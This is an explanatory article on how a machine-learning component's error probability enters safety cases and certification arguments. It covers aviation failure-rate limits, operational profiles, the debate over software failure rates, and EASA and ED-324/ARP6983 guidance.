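# Safety cases for machine-learning components in operation: how a model's error probability enters a certification argument

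## Safety cases, failure-rate targets and the trouble with learned models

A safety case (or assurance case) is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Regulators of railways, nuclear plants and some medical devices ask for one before they let a system into service, and developers of automated vehicles now write them too. Many of these systems contain a learned component, meaning one or more trained models and the processing around them. Examples include a neural network that finds pedestrians in a camera image and one that locates the runway for an aircraft on approach.

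Every machine-learning component gives wrong outputs at some frequency. Certification rules limit how often a dangerous failure may happen, to one per million operating hours for some functions and one per billion for others. Anyone putting a learned component into service has to relate its error rate to that limit. Engineers developed the established methods for hardware that wears out and for software that people write line by line, and a trained model doesn't closely resemble either.

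### Claims, argument and evidence

Rushby (2011) says in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that all certification has the same basic parts: claims about safety, evidence about the system, and an argument for why the evidence justifies the claims. The evidence can be about the product (test results, mathematical proofs) or about how people built it (their qualifications, the coding rules they followed). A small safety case for a car that must stop at stop signs might run as follows.

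- Claim: on public roads in Germany, the car fails to stop at a stop sign no more often than the agreed limit.
- Argument: the car misses a sign only if the camera system overlooks it and the digital map lacks it too, and the two seldom go wrong at the same sign.
- Evidence: test results on recorded stop signs, an audit of the map, and a study of the signs that either of them missed.

A reviewer would challenge the middle line, because the camera and the map can fail together. If a road crew put up a sign last week and scaffolding half hides it, both could get it wrong, and the claim could be false even if the tests and the audit were flawless.

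A complete argument must cover every circumstance of operation, including faults in the system's parts and bad behaviour in its surroundings. It also grows with the design. In Rushby's example, designers add an automatic system to detect and suppress fires in an aircraft's cargo hold, and must then consider how that system might fail and what new dangers it introduces.

Long arguments are hard to follow in prose, so engineers often draw them, most commonly in goal structuring notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Rectangles hold claims, called "goals", and parallelograms hold strategies, the reasoning that breaks a goal into smaller ones. Rounded boxes hold context, such as the roads and weather the claim covers. Circles at the bottom refer to evidence, and a small diamond marks an unfinished branch.

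The diagram makes gaps easier to find, but a bad argument can look as orderly as a good one. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found the aircraft's safety case worthless. He warned that if the top box of the diagram already contains the claim that the aircraft is acceptably safe, its writers can end up confirming what they assumed.

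Applicants usually get aircraft software approved by following a standard that sets out the documents, reviews and tests to produce, without writing an explicit safety argument. Rushby regards such a standard as a generic safety case for a whole class of systems, because the committee that wrote it debated which evidence would be enough, though it generally did not record its reasoning. Standards work well when new systems resemble old ones, because they draw on decades of experience. With an unfamiliar system, an applicant can supply every required item without anyone having to check whether the items still support the safety claim. Learned components are unfamiliar in this sense, so *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses explicit assurance cases where standards have gaps.

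### Where one in a billion comes from

The best-known limit in the field, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, goes back to Concorde. An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the history. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Severe accidents caused by systems should therefore stay below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour in total.

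A total of that kind is awkward to use, since nobody can say whether an aircraft meets it until someone has analysed every system on board. When the authority carried the Concorde rules over into its general requirements, it assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The figure of one hundred did not come from a count, and an account of the parallel European rule by the aviation training firm Sassofia (2024) calls it an arbitrary assumption.

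Rushby gives a second derivation of the same figure. It assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in all. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of these hundred conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a rate of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby points out that these assumptions fit recent aircraft types less well, because those types have thousands of aircraft with heavier use and longer lives. If 3,000 aircraft each flew the same number of hours as in the original example, and all hundred conditions occurred at the limiting rate, about thirty catastrophes would be expected (3 × 10⁸ hours × 10⁻⁷ per hour).

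The FAA says that its probability limits are not accident-rate goals, and that it has left them unchanged because safety in service remains acceptable when designers use them alongside fail-safe design and engineering judgement. It requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, whatever the failure's calculated probability, and it does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It does accept results up to three times the limit, because data on component failures are seldom precise. The limits are meant only for "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, and it is far from obvious that a trained model is one.

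Engineers connect a limit to the parts of a system by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that starts from one failure condition and traces the smaller failures that could cause it. When any one of several failures could cause the condition alone, its probability is roughly the sum of theirs. When all of them must happen together, the probabilities are multiplied instead, if the failures are independent.

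Other sectors have limits of their own. They look alike on the page, and people do compare them directly, but they cover different things.

| Sector and measure | Upper limit on dangerous failures | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aircraft: severity of the failure condition (FAA) | Major 10⁻⁵, hazardous 10⁻⁷, catastrophic 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | The whole failure condition, but the calculation includes only statistically controllable causes |
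| Industrial systems: safety integrity levels (SIL) of IEC 61508 | SIL 1 to SIL 4: 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁸ per hour; for functions that act on demand, 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁴ per demand | The whole safety function on paper; only random faults in practice |
| Road vehicles: hardware metric of ISO 26262 | Integrity levels B and C 10⁻⁷, level D 10⁻⁸ per hour | Random hardware failure only |
| Rail signalling: tolerable hazard rates | SIL 1 to SIL 4: 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁸ per hour and function | The whole function as a target; numerical proof for random failure only |

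IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety functions, and its row contains two kinds of number. The first is a failure rate per hour, used for functions that run continuously, such as collision avoidance. The second is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a function that runs only when needed, such as an emergency stop, fails when it is needed.

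### Random and systematic failure

A random failure comes from physical degradation, such as a capacitor drying out or a connector corroding, and nobody can predict exactly when it will happen. But a manufacturer that has tracked a hundred thousand capacitors can state how many fail per million hours. If the failure rate λ is constant, the probability of a failure within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The benefit of redundancy can also be calculated. If each of two channels fails with probability 10⁻⁵ in a given hour, and the failures are independent, both fail in that hour with probability 10⁻¹⁰.

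A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Software does not wear out, and, as Kläs and colleagues explain, it gives the same output every time for a given input and internal state. Safety standards therefore contain no probabilistic targets for it. Running a copy of the program on a second computer gives no protection against such failures, because both copies go wrong on the same input. The FAA calls a mistake in development an "error", which may cause a failure but is not itself a failure.

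Random faults, such as a worn relay, and systematic faults, such as a wrong line of code, can both cause a train collision, so both contribute to the real rate of dangerous failures. Yet in the practice that Kläs and colleagues describe, engineers check the numerical target against random faults alone. For systematic faults, they rely on avoiding them, removing them and building systems that tolerate them.

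### Assurance levels in place of rates

For aircraft software, that reliance takes the form of a development assurance level, which sets how rigorously a function must be developed based on how severe its failure would be. The FAA reasons that engineers can test a simple system exhaustively and correct the errors they find. In a complex or highly integrated system, they cannot determine all the states, or there are too many to test. The applicant then reduces errors through disciplined development, which must be stricter when the possible effects are worse.

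The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for software with no effect on safety. Rushby describes them as they stood in DO-178B, the industry guideline that DO-178C has since replaced. DO-178B had 66 objectives covering plans, reviews, tests and the tracing of each requirement into the code. All 66 applied at level A, 65 at B, 57 at C and 28 at D, and people independent of the development team had to carry out some of them. One level A objective is a demanding form of test coverage, in which tests derived from the requirements must show that each condition inside a decision in the code has its own effect on the outcome. Besides testing the code, this forces the requirements to be very detailed and exposes code that no requirement explains.

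Failure conditions have tolerable rates, while the levels require increasing evidence that the software is correct. Rushby asks why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate. He favours an answer from Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, and others. They treat the evidence as support for the claim that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it operates. Nobody can be certain of this, but one can assign it a probability, which stricter development should raise. Only imperfect software can fail, so the probability of a failure cannot exceed the probability that the software is imperfect.

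The record gives the practice some support. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents came later, in 2018 and 2019. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, much as its requirements had specified. Those accidents fit another of his observations, that most software errors lie in the requirements. He also doubts that the guideline deserves all the credit for the earlier record, since investigators study every accident, each generation of airliners resembles the last, and a few firms with long experience build the systems. The developer of a first automated vehicle can rely much less on these advantages.

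### What a learned model lacks

Development assurance depends on a written specification of what each part should do. For many learned components nobody can supply one, which is often why engineers chose to train a model. They can write a requirement such as "detect pedestrians", but no one knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values.

The specification of a learned component is in effect its set of training examples, according to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). This specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that the model's answer for an input between two training examples will lie between the answers for those examples. Some learning algorithms have difficulty meeting this assumption.

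Reviewers can still inspect the program that runs the model, and it may well satisfy every objective for conventional software. But a typical neural network's program mostly multiplies and adds, with few branches, so a handful of tests can cover all of it without revealing anything about the millions of learned numbers that determine whether the network detects a pedestrian. Verification has to rely on testing because existing methods of formal proof can certify a model against only some narrow classes of disturbance, such as changes to an image below a set size, and, according to the National Academies, do not scale to large networks.

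Developers of a trained model know before they start that some of its outputs will be wrong, whereas a wrong output in conventional software is a defect that a programmer can correct. The National Academies say that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect", and list several causes. Training data have gaps, and the people who label them make mistakes. Models also pick up accidental patterns. One system for telling bears from dogs, for example, relied on snow in the background as a sign of a bear. Training also favours common cases over rare ones because it aims for a low average error. This seems the most damaging problem for a safety argument, because a good average can conceal poor performance in the unusual situations where an accident is likely. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards partly for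 this reason.

Littlewood's answer is therefore of little use for a perception model, since nobody would assign a meaningful probability to its being perfect. Its developers also cannot take a failure rate directly from its per-image error rate. A model that is wrong on one image in a thousand and receives ten images a second makes about 36 errors an hour, far above a limit of 10⁻⁹. Most of these errors probably do no harm, because the next image corrects them or the object was irrelevant. But the per-image error rate does not show how many are harmful, and it is neither a rate per hour nor a probability of failure on demand. In the stop-sign example, the relevant failure is missing the sign throughout the approach, and errors on successive images of the same sign tend to occur together.

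Kläs and colleagues would still give the learned component a numerical target. They argue that systematic faults are likely to remain in it and that statistical methods can estimate how often operation will trigger them. Other engineers dispute that a model can have a failure rate at all if it always returns the same output for the same input.

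## Deciding what counts as a failure and whether it has a probability

Once a trained model's parameters are fixed, if it gets an image wrong, it will get that image wrong every time. Pai (2025) accepts this in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* but still gives such a model a probability of failure. Pai attributes the randomness to the inputs, since nobody knows which image will arrive next.

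### Where the chance comes from

His definition is a sum over every input x that the model could receive:

P(failure) = Σₓ 1(x) · P(x)

The operational profile gives P(x), the probability that the next input is x. The indicator 1(x) equals 1 if the model's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The formula therefore adds up the probabilities of the inputs the model gets wrong. If inputs keep arriving according to the profile, the share of wrong outputs approaches this sum.

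Suppose only four images can ever reach a stop-sign detector, and it fails on two of them. One fleet of cars drives in a city, mostly by day. Another drives in winter, when the sun is low, on country roads where hedges grow over the signs.

| Image | Output | 1(x) | P(x), city fleet | P(x), country fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in daylight | Right | 0 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Sign at night | Right | 0 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
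| Sign against low sun | Wrong | 1 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Sign half hidden by leaves | Wrong | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| **Probability of failure** | | | **0.03** | **0.20** |

Both fleets run the same model, but it fails nearly seven times as often in the country. In a third fleet that never encountered low sun or leaves, the same model's probability of failure would be zero. A failure probability depends on both the model and the profile, so a safety case that gives the probability without the profile is incomplete.

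Machine-learning researchers call a model's expected loss on new inputs its generalisation error. Pai proves that for a yes-or-no classifier this equals the failure probability when the loss is one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one. Engineers cannot calculate it exactly for real images because they cannot list every possible image or know its probability, so they have to estimate it by drawing test inputs from the profile and counting errors.

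The formula also assumes that the output depends only on the current input. That holds for Pai's example, a network without feedback loops that detects signs in single images. But for a component that tracks objects from one image to the next, x has to include the earlier images, or whatever the component has stored about them.

A deterministic model's errors can still look random to someone in a moving car. Two successive images from the car are never the same pixel for pixel, so the model can find a sign in one and miss it in the next, though a person would notice no difference. An engineer who has kept the recording can reproduce every one of these errors.

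### Models that sample their outputs

A generative model computes a probability for each of many possible outputs. Developers can have the program always take the most probable output or draw one at random according to those probabilities. Drawing at random adds a second source of chance.

This could matter for the driving systems in Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*. These systems use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a passenger's instructions and generate driving actions along with an explanation in words. If developers let such a system sample its actions, the car might brake for a scene on one run and drive on in the next. In the formula, q(x), the probability that the output for x is wrong, then replaces the indicator:

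P(failure) = Σₓ q(x) · P(x)

Suppose a sampling version of the stop-sign detector always misses the half-hidden sign, misses the sign against low sun half the time, and misses the daylight sign once in a thousand runs. For the city fleet, the probability of failure is 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.001, or about 0.021. A tester who ran the daylight image once would almost certainly record a pass, and an investigator who replayed an incident might not see the failure again. With sampling, one pass no longer shows that the detector handles an input correctly every time. Developers can avoid this problem by always taking the most probable output instead of sampling, if the system still drives well that way.

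The instructions also add to the input. Yu and colleagues give the example of a car that obeys an instruction to reverse without properly assessing the situation, and hits a pedestrian. An operational profile for such a car has to cover what passengers will say and when, which seems harder to estimate than how often it rains.

### Which errors are dangerous

The formula counts all wrong outputs equally, which a safety case can't do. If one image in a thousand contains a stop sign, a model that always answers "no sign" is right on 99.9% of images but misses every sign. Kläs and colleagues avoid this by counting only over images that contain a stop sign. In their example, a safety violation occurs when the component misses a stop sign and doesn't warn that it may be wrong. A miss doesn't count if the component flags its answer as doubtful, because the car can then slow down. False alarms don't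 count either.

Failures to act and unneeded actions can require different units of measurement. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, describes a simplified device for the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, which should act when an input line stays high for a set time. If the line stays high that long and the device doesn't act, it has failed on a demand, and engineers can count such failures per demand. The device can also shut the reactor down for no reason. No demand precedes that failure, so engineers have to count it over time. Missed and phantom stop signs differ in the same way, and a single error rate that mixes them can't be checked against a limit per demand or a limit per hour.

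Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. An earlier safety analysis of the system treated a missing alert and the loss of the alert function as the same event. Pai separates them because an alert can also be missing when all the equipment is available and working but the model did not detect the sign. A hazard analysis limited to the effects of each part breaking down will miss this failure, which is the typical failure of a learned component.

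What counts as a failure also depends on what the rest of the system does with the output. A false alarm that only lights a warning in the cockpit is mostly a nuisance, although crews learn to ignore a warning that is often false. If the same output applies the brakes, the false alarm stops an aircraft on an active taxiway. A team that reuses a model for a new function therefore has to define its failures again, even if the model stays the same.

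Defining a failure also requires deciding how long an error must last. In March 2018 an experimental Uber vehicle killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) recounts that the system had sensed her as an obstacle but kept changing and resetting its classification of her in the five seconds before the collision. It did not brake until a fraction of a second before impact. Scoring each image separately would have credited the system with detecting something in many of them, but the outcome depended on whether it settled on a usable answer while there was still time to stop.

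When a model outputs a quantity, such as the distance to a pedestrian or the position of a runway, its answer is never exactly right, so engineers have to choose how large an error counts as a failure. They should base that choice on how much error the system can tolerate. If the car leaves a margin of three metres when it brakes, an error of one metre may be harmless, but an error of four metres is not.

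With these choices made, a failure definition for the stop-sign component might read: "On an approach to a stop sign that applies to the car's lane, the component has neither reported the sign nor declared its output unreliable by the last point at which the car can brake comfortably to a halt." This definition sets the unit (one approach) and the deadline. It covers only misses, so false alarms need a separate definition. To count failures, the team must record, among other things, where that last point was on each approach.

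A team that doesn't decide what counts as a failure can make a system more dangerous while its scores improve. Suppose an old model made 90 false alarms and 10 misses on a test set, and a retrained one makes 30 false alarms and 20 misses. Total errors have halved even though misses, the dangerous errors, have doubled. *Safety*, a chapter from a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning in production, makes the same point with an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a pressure tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve can make the tank safer even with thinner walls.

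### The argument over failure rates

In August 2023, Pai posted *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* to System Safety, a mailing list for safety engineers (Pai, 2023). He explained that the committee drafting ARP6983, the aviation industry's planned guidance on machine learning, was debating whether a model has failure modes and failure rates at all. Opinion had split just as it does over conventional software. He also thought that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was contradicting itself, because its draft guidance accepted failure rates for models while its position was that software has none.

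In an earlier exchange on the list, a member circulated a taxonomy of machine-learning failures, and Jones (2019) replied in *Failure Modes in ML* that "Machine learned models are essentially programs" and that programs do not always behave as people expect. If he is right, any good argument against failure rates for programs also applies to models.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), both software-safety consultants, set out that argument at length in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They hold that hardware statistics rest on physical mechanisms such as corrosion and fatigue, which software lacks, and that a program's reliability is either 1 or 0. They cite the warning in DO-178C that an assurance level does not imply a failure rate.

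They mainly dispute the assumption that running a program is a Bernoulli process, a series of trials that each succeed or fail, with the same probability of success every time, like repeated tosses of one coin. They give several counterexamples.

- A program adds one to a counter on each run, and the counter returns to zero after 65,535. The program works 65,535 times in a row and is certain to fail on the next run.
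- A program can't handle 29 February. Someone who starts it on 1 March 2016 observes 35,040 hours without a failure, and it fails the next day.
- A million copies of a program run for an hour each. Together they make a million hours, but they give no assurance that any copy will run for two.

Ladkin argued in a 2022 reply that the examples break the rules of the method and so do not refute it. An engineer must first define a trial, with a known starting state, a triggering input and an outcome, and then show that earlier trials do not affect later ones. The program with the counter carries its memory from run to run, so its runs are not Bernoulli trials. They can be if the engineer resets the memory each time, as with the shutdown device. In the leap-year example the date is an input, and the observed profile never contained 29 February, so the statistics do not support confidence about that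 untried input.

He compares the situation to a company that tests its coins indoors in summer and sells them to people who toss them outside in winter. The company can vouch for its results only when the conditions that affect a toss match those of its tests, which may include the wind but not the time of day. He notes that British nuclear regulation requires statistical evaluation of emergency systems, and that the industry believes, after decades of experience, that it understands the environment in which those systems work.

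Both sides agree that software fails systematically. Daniels and Tudor quote an earlier paper in which Ladkin and Bev Littlewood say so and add that the uncertainty is about when a program will receive an input that makes it fail. The two sides disagree over whether engineers can know the operational profile well enough, and keep the trials independent enough, for the resulting number to mean anything. On that reading, software can have a failure rate, but perhaps nobody is in a position to state it.

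### How the arguments apply to a learned model

The counterexample with the counter applies fully to a tracker that keeps memory between images, but hardly applies to a frozen network that keeps none.

The leap-year example raises a more serious problem. A programmer who suspects trouble with dates can search the code for every place that uses one, but nobody can search a network this way for the features that affect its output. In Ladkin's terms, the coin company doesn't know whether wind matters, or whether there are other influences it has never considered. He writes in his 2024 article that statistical methods could in theory be used on such "black box" software, but that they remain controversial for safety-related software.

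The answer "1 or 0" is less useful for a perception model. Engineers may reasonably hope that the answer is 1 for a conventional program of modest size, but they already know that it is 0 for a perception model. Because it is 0 for every such model, good or bad, it doesn't help them decide which to put into service. Someone still has to decide how many misses in a test set are acceptable, and a team that sets this limit is using a failure frequency, even if it doesn't use that term.

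Pai's 2025 paper goes further and includes the model in a fault tree. Recommended practice in aviation allows only hardware failures as basic events in a quantitative tree and leaves out errors in conventional software. Pai follows this practice for the rest of his system but adds "insufficient performance" of the learned component as an event with a probability. He acknowledges that this departs from the recommended practice.

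His definition would work equally well for the software he leaves out, which also returns wrong outputs on some inputs, so the reason for treating the two differently has to be practical. A learned model makes enough errors for a test to measure their frequency, and engineers can often sample its inputs, such as views of a road. Errors in well-developed flight software are so rare that a test of feasible length would probably find none. This difference may also be the best defence of EASA against the charge of contradiction, though it makes the distinction between models and software a matter of degree.

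Pai's argument is weaker where he derives his requirements by treating the model's results on successive images as independent. He concedes that they are not, but says the assumption does no harm as long as engineers use it only to set requirements and then verify the component on real image sequences. That verification is essential because two models can each miss one image in ten and still differ greatly in how many signs they miss. Suppose a car overlooks a sign only if its model misses the sign in three images running. The car overlooks one sign in a thousand if the first model's misses are independent, but one in ten if the second model misses every image of one sign in ten and no images of the others. Both models meet the same per-image requirement. Pai's requirement on missed signs per taxi operation would reveal the second model's problem, but only if the test data preserve whole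 approaches. It is safer to let x in the formula stand for an entire approach from the start.

### What each position commits the safety case to

To justify a failure probability for the model, a team needs a written definition of failure, an operational profile it can describe and sample from, a fixed version of the model, and trials that do not influence one another. The claim then holds only while the model operates under that profile.

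A team that refuses to give the model a probability still has to enter a value in the fault tree. For ordinary software in the United States, the convention is apparently to enter a failure rate of zero. *Difference between software reliability and astrology* (Daniels, 2024) quotes a message from Mike Ellims, who reported from conversations with FAA representatives that analysts should do this because nobody can estimate the true rate reliably. This account is second-hand, and Ellims did not claim to be an expert. The convention makes some sense where strict development has made errors very unlikely and the tree exists to check the hardware.

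It gives absurd results for a learned component. Suppose a car overlooks a stop sign only if the camera component misses it and the map also lacks it. Suppose further that the map lacks one sign in a thousand and that the two errors are independent.

| Entry for the camera component | Chance of overlooking a sign |
|---|---|
| Zero, as for conventional software | 0 |
| Measured miss probability of 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ |
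| Certain failure | 10⁻³ |

If the model's failure probability is set to zero in the tree, the calculated risk is zero however bad the map is, and the analysis would let the designers remove the map altogether. A team that won't measure the model therefore has only the option in the bottom row, which is to assume that the model fails whenever it can and show that the rest of the system is safe regardless. This argument is sound if the rest of the system is strong enough. Often it isn't, because designers tend to use learned components for tasks that nothing else on board can do. Kläs and colleagues say that it is often hardly possible to take such a component completely out of the safety-critical path.

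A failure probability does not replace disciplined development. For example, a wrong unit conversion in the code that prepares the images is an ordinary programming error that reviewers can find and correct. Pai expects aviation rules to require both a development assurance level for the learned component as a whole and a numerical target that its designers must connect to the model's measured performance.

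## Finding out what the certification rules ask for

Pai expects an assurance level for the learned component plus a number tied to its measured performance, and European aviation guidance has come close to that. But no regulator in aviation, road transport, rail or industrial machinery appears to have set a failure rate specifically for learned components. Regulators set a limit for a function or a whole vehicle, or ask the developer to propose one, and the developer has to work out how much of that limit to allocate to the model.

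A developer first needs to know how severe a failure of the function would be, whether the rules allow a learned component at that severity, and what evidence they require. In aviation the answers are fairly precise, though most come from guidance and drafts that are not yet binding.

### What EASA's guidance covers

EASA published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* in March 2024. The paper has no legal force, and EASA does not yet consider it definitive or detailed guidance. Applicants still have to consider it, because EASA can use it in a project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle an issue that existing rules leave open.

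The levels in the title describe how much authority the machine has. A Level 1 system assists a person, who makes every decision and carries out every action. A Level 2 system may choose and carry out actions itself, but the pilot or controller can override it at any time. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, which depend on how bad a failure would be. A traffic display that only advises the pilot is Level 1 on EASA's scale, but it could still need a high assurance level if pilots came to rely on it to avoid collisions.

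EASA calls a learned component an "AI/ML constituent". The constituent includes the conventional processing before and after the model, so the safety assessment can account for a filter that removes some of the model's errors.

As a general principle, a system with a learned component should expose people to no more risk than an equivalent traditional one. Since nobody can trace a trained model's behaviour to written requirements, EASA adds "learning assurance" to the usual development assurance. The applicant has to show that the training data are correct and represent the operational design domain, that the trained model performs well enough on data it has not seen, and that it remains stable under small disturbances.

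### The level C limit

EASA will initially accept a learned component only if nothing inside it needs assurance level A or B. On an aircraft, the highest remaining level is C, which normally applies to functions whose failure would be major at worst, for example because it significantly increases the crew's workload. The limit for such failures is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, ten thousand times looser than the 10⁻⁹ limit for catastrophic failures. EASA will accept components trained without labelled examples only at level D.

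EASA says it set this limit because there is little operating experience with its guidance, and because nobody has yet settled how an applicant could show compliance with some difficult objectives at the highest levels. Neither reason implies that a learned component could never be safe enough for level A or B, and EASA intends to revisit the limit as experience grows.

Designers also cannot use redundancy to get around the limit. In conventional aircraft design, an item can sometimes have a lower assurance level if a second, independent item would also have to fail before anything dangerous happened. EASA does not allow this reduction inside a learned component. Suppose a component contains two neural networks and gives a wrong answer only if both are wrong. If the component needs level C, its designers must develop both networks to level C, even if they can argue that the networks seldom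 fail together.

The restriction covers items inside the component, and EASA still refers applicants to the ordinary aviation guideline, ARP4754B, for assigning levels across the system. Under that guideline, some contributors to a catastrophic failure condition can have level C if an independent contributor has level A. A learned component might therefore be able to contribute to a highly critical function as long as conventional equipment can prevent the catastrophe on its own. EASA's wording seems to allow this, but an applicant would need the agency's agreement before basing a design on it.

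### How EASA treats error rates

Under Objective SA-01, the applicant has to assess the safety of every system that contains a learned component and address any issues that machine learning introduces. EASA's example of how to get from the model's errors to safety requirements runs roughly as follows.

1. Describe the model's inputs and outputs and the processing around it.
2. List the ways the component can fail, and how the system could detect each.
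3. Choose performance metrics, and set the thresholds they must reach for the system to meet its safety objectives.
4. Translate the metrics into a probability for each type of failure.
5. Add a margin, because the model will probably do worse in operation than on its training data.
6. Work out how the later processing changes the probabilities.
7. Find the conditions in which errors are unusually frequent, and restrict the model's use there or protect the system in some other way.
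8. Write the resulting safety requirements.

The margin in step 5 comes from the generalisation gap, the difference between the error on the training data (E_in) and the error on new data from the same source (E_out). If an applicant can bound the gap, then

E_out ≤ E_in + bound on the gap.

Suppose a model that detects other aircraft misses 2% of those in its training images, and the applicant can show that its miss rate on new images is at most one percentage point higher. The safety assessment should then use 3%. If the system can't tolerate a 3% miss rate, EASA suggests constraining the learning process to get a tighter bound, or changing the system's architecture.

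EASA points out that these errors are averages, so results can be much worse in some conditions, such as low sun. Step 7 is meant to find those conditions, but it can find only the ones the applicant thought to examine.

Together, these steps give a learned component something very like a failure rate. EASA accepts an imprecise result, since data on hardware failures are often imprecise too, and asks applicants to handle both kinds of uncertainty conservatively. The comparison with hardware is limited, because tests on photographs of aircraft over Switzerland may reveal little about the same model's misses over the Gulf. EASA concedes in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs more investigation.

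The demand for a conservative probability also applies only "when a quantitative safety (support) assessment is required". Major failure conditions often don't require one. The FAA's guidance on system safety, for instance, lets applicants show by qualitative analysis that many of these conditions are sufficiently unlikely, and expects a full calculation mainly for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. The level C limit thus keeps learned components out of most assessments where their failure probability would be decisive. An applicant at level C still has to measure the model's performance and justify the threshold, but may never have to defend a figure such as 10⁻⁵ per hour for the model itself. The applicant should agree with the authority early on whether such a figure is needed, because the answer largely determines how much testing the project needs.

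EASA also wants a plan for inputs outside the operational design domain, where the measured performance no longer applies. The system has to detect such inputs and continue operating safely without the model's output. EASA notes that this is fairly simple for a few sensor readings and much harder for images.

### Proposed changes to the European rules

EASA published a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also covers Level 3 systems, which may operate with the responsible person at a distance or absent.

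It may also loosen the link between severity and assurance level. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial essay on the opening chapters, describes a new "net safety benefit" concept. If an applicant demonstrates that a system makes operations safer overall, the system's required assurance level could drop by one step. A board at EASA would judge each case, and the most catastrophic failure conditions would be excluded. If EASA keeps its level C limit, this could allow learned components in some functions that now need level B. It would be risky for a developer to plan on this before the final text appears.

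EASA is also preparing binding rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, the first step in a formal rule change. EASA says the notice contains detailed trustworthiness specifications that apply the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (AIN, 2025) describes it as the first half of a two-stage proposal, covering systems that assist people or work in a team with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 EASA was moving toward requirements for particular domains of aviation. Until those are settled, applicants deal with EASA project by project.

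A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that month suggests which questions an applicant can expect in the first meetings. It recommends asking what the system should not be used for, whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and rare conditions, how the developers selected and labelled the data, and how the evidence connects to the safety assessment. The list does not include a request for a failure rate, but an applicant will have trouble answering the last question if nobody on the project has decided what the model's measured errors mean for the aircraft.

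### The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983

Regulators usually leave the details of development to industry standards, as they did with DO-178C for software. A joint committee of EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, and SAE International, the engineering society, is writing the counterpart for learned components, a single text with two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. The committee was formed in 2019, and when it briefed the FAA in August 2025 it was aiming to finish the standard in June 2026. In October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027, so the first applicants may have to interpret the standard without them.

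*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August briefing from SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The first ballot at SAE had drawn about 1,800 comments, and the committee warned that the content could still change. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, up to level C. An applicant still begins with an ordinary hazard assessment and cannot use the standard if that assessment gives a level above C. The committee left human factors and information security to other documents, and plans to add techniques such as reinforcement learning in a second issue.

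The draft and EASA's guidance agree on level C for aircraft but differ for ground-based air traffic control, which has its own scales, including AL and SWAL. Level 1 is the strictest on both. The draft allows learned components up to AL 3 and SWAL 2, but EASA's Issue 02 excludes both levels. If neither document changes, a ground system could comply with the industry standard and still be too critical for EASA to accept.

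In the dispute over failure rates, the committee sided with those who treat a model as software. The committee states in its briefing that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The model may also have "Open Problem Reports", which are records of known defects that remain in approved software. Only the hardware that runs the model fails at random. But the briefing also equates machine-learning safety with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of error, which sounds much more like a statistical view.

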